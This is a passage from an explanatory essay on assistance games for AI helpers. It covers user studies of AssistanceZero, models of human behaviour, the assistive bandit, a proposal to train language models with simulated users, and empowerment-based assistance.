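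In one study, human participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human helper, and were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

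In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues address the computing problem with the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games in which the same human and assistant interact repeatedly. They measure performance by the difference between what the pair earned and what the best pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. This approach suits a robot that bakes for Alice every week better than one that makes a single pie.

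### The wrong idea of Alice

A robot estimates the value of waiting for Alice by predicting what she will do, so a faster algorithm doesn't help if the prediction is bad. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior with recordings of five people building houses. The model closest to the noisily rational human was the worst at predicting what people did. It had completed 79% of a house after three minutes, when real people had completed 25%. An assistant trained with this model as its partner would expect people to need much less help than they do.

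Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The best compromise, a model that combined imitation with planning, completed 26% of a house in three minutes and 91% in twenty, compared with 25% and 95% for real people. It also generally produced the best assistants.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still finding out what they like, choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs while a robot tries to help. The robot improved their results when it had the right model of how they learned, but it could leave them worse off than having no robot if it assumed they already knew what they wanted. If Alice orders cherry pie once to see whether she likes it, a robot that makes this mistake may keep baking cherry pies.

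Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in assistance games too. Messages would be the actions, a written description of a task would be the hidden goal, and a second model would play the user. A third model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask about anything too complicated for the user to explain in one or two messages. The balance between asking and guessing would follow from the rewards and the user's behaviour, whereas in abstention training researchers had to choose what share of tasks should be unanswerable.

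But that balance would depend on how the simulated user ends a conversation. In the pie example, if the user always answered, the assistant would learn that p is 100% and never practise guessing. Training should therefore include users who leave after one message, some because they are satisfied and others because they have given up. The judge would have to score both kinds of conversation against what the user wanted.

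*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids estimating the person's goal, on the grounds that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead to serious harm. It builds on empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions influence what happens later. A finished crust leaves all three of Alice's pies possible, while adding apples rules out two. A robot designed only to keep her options open would make the crust and stop there, even if she never came home.
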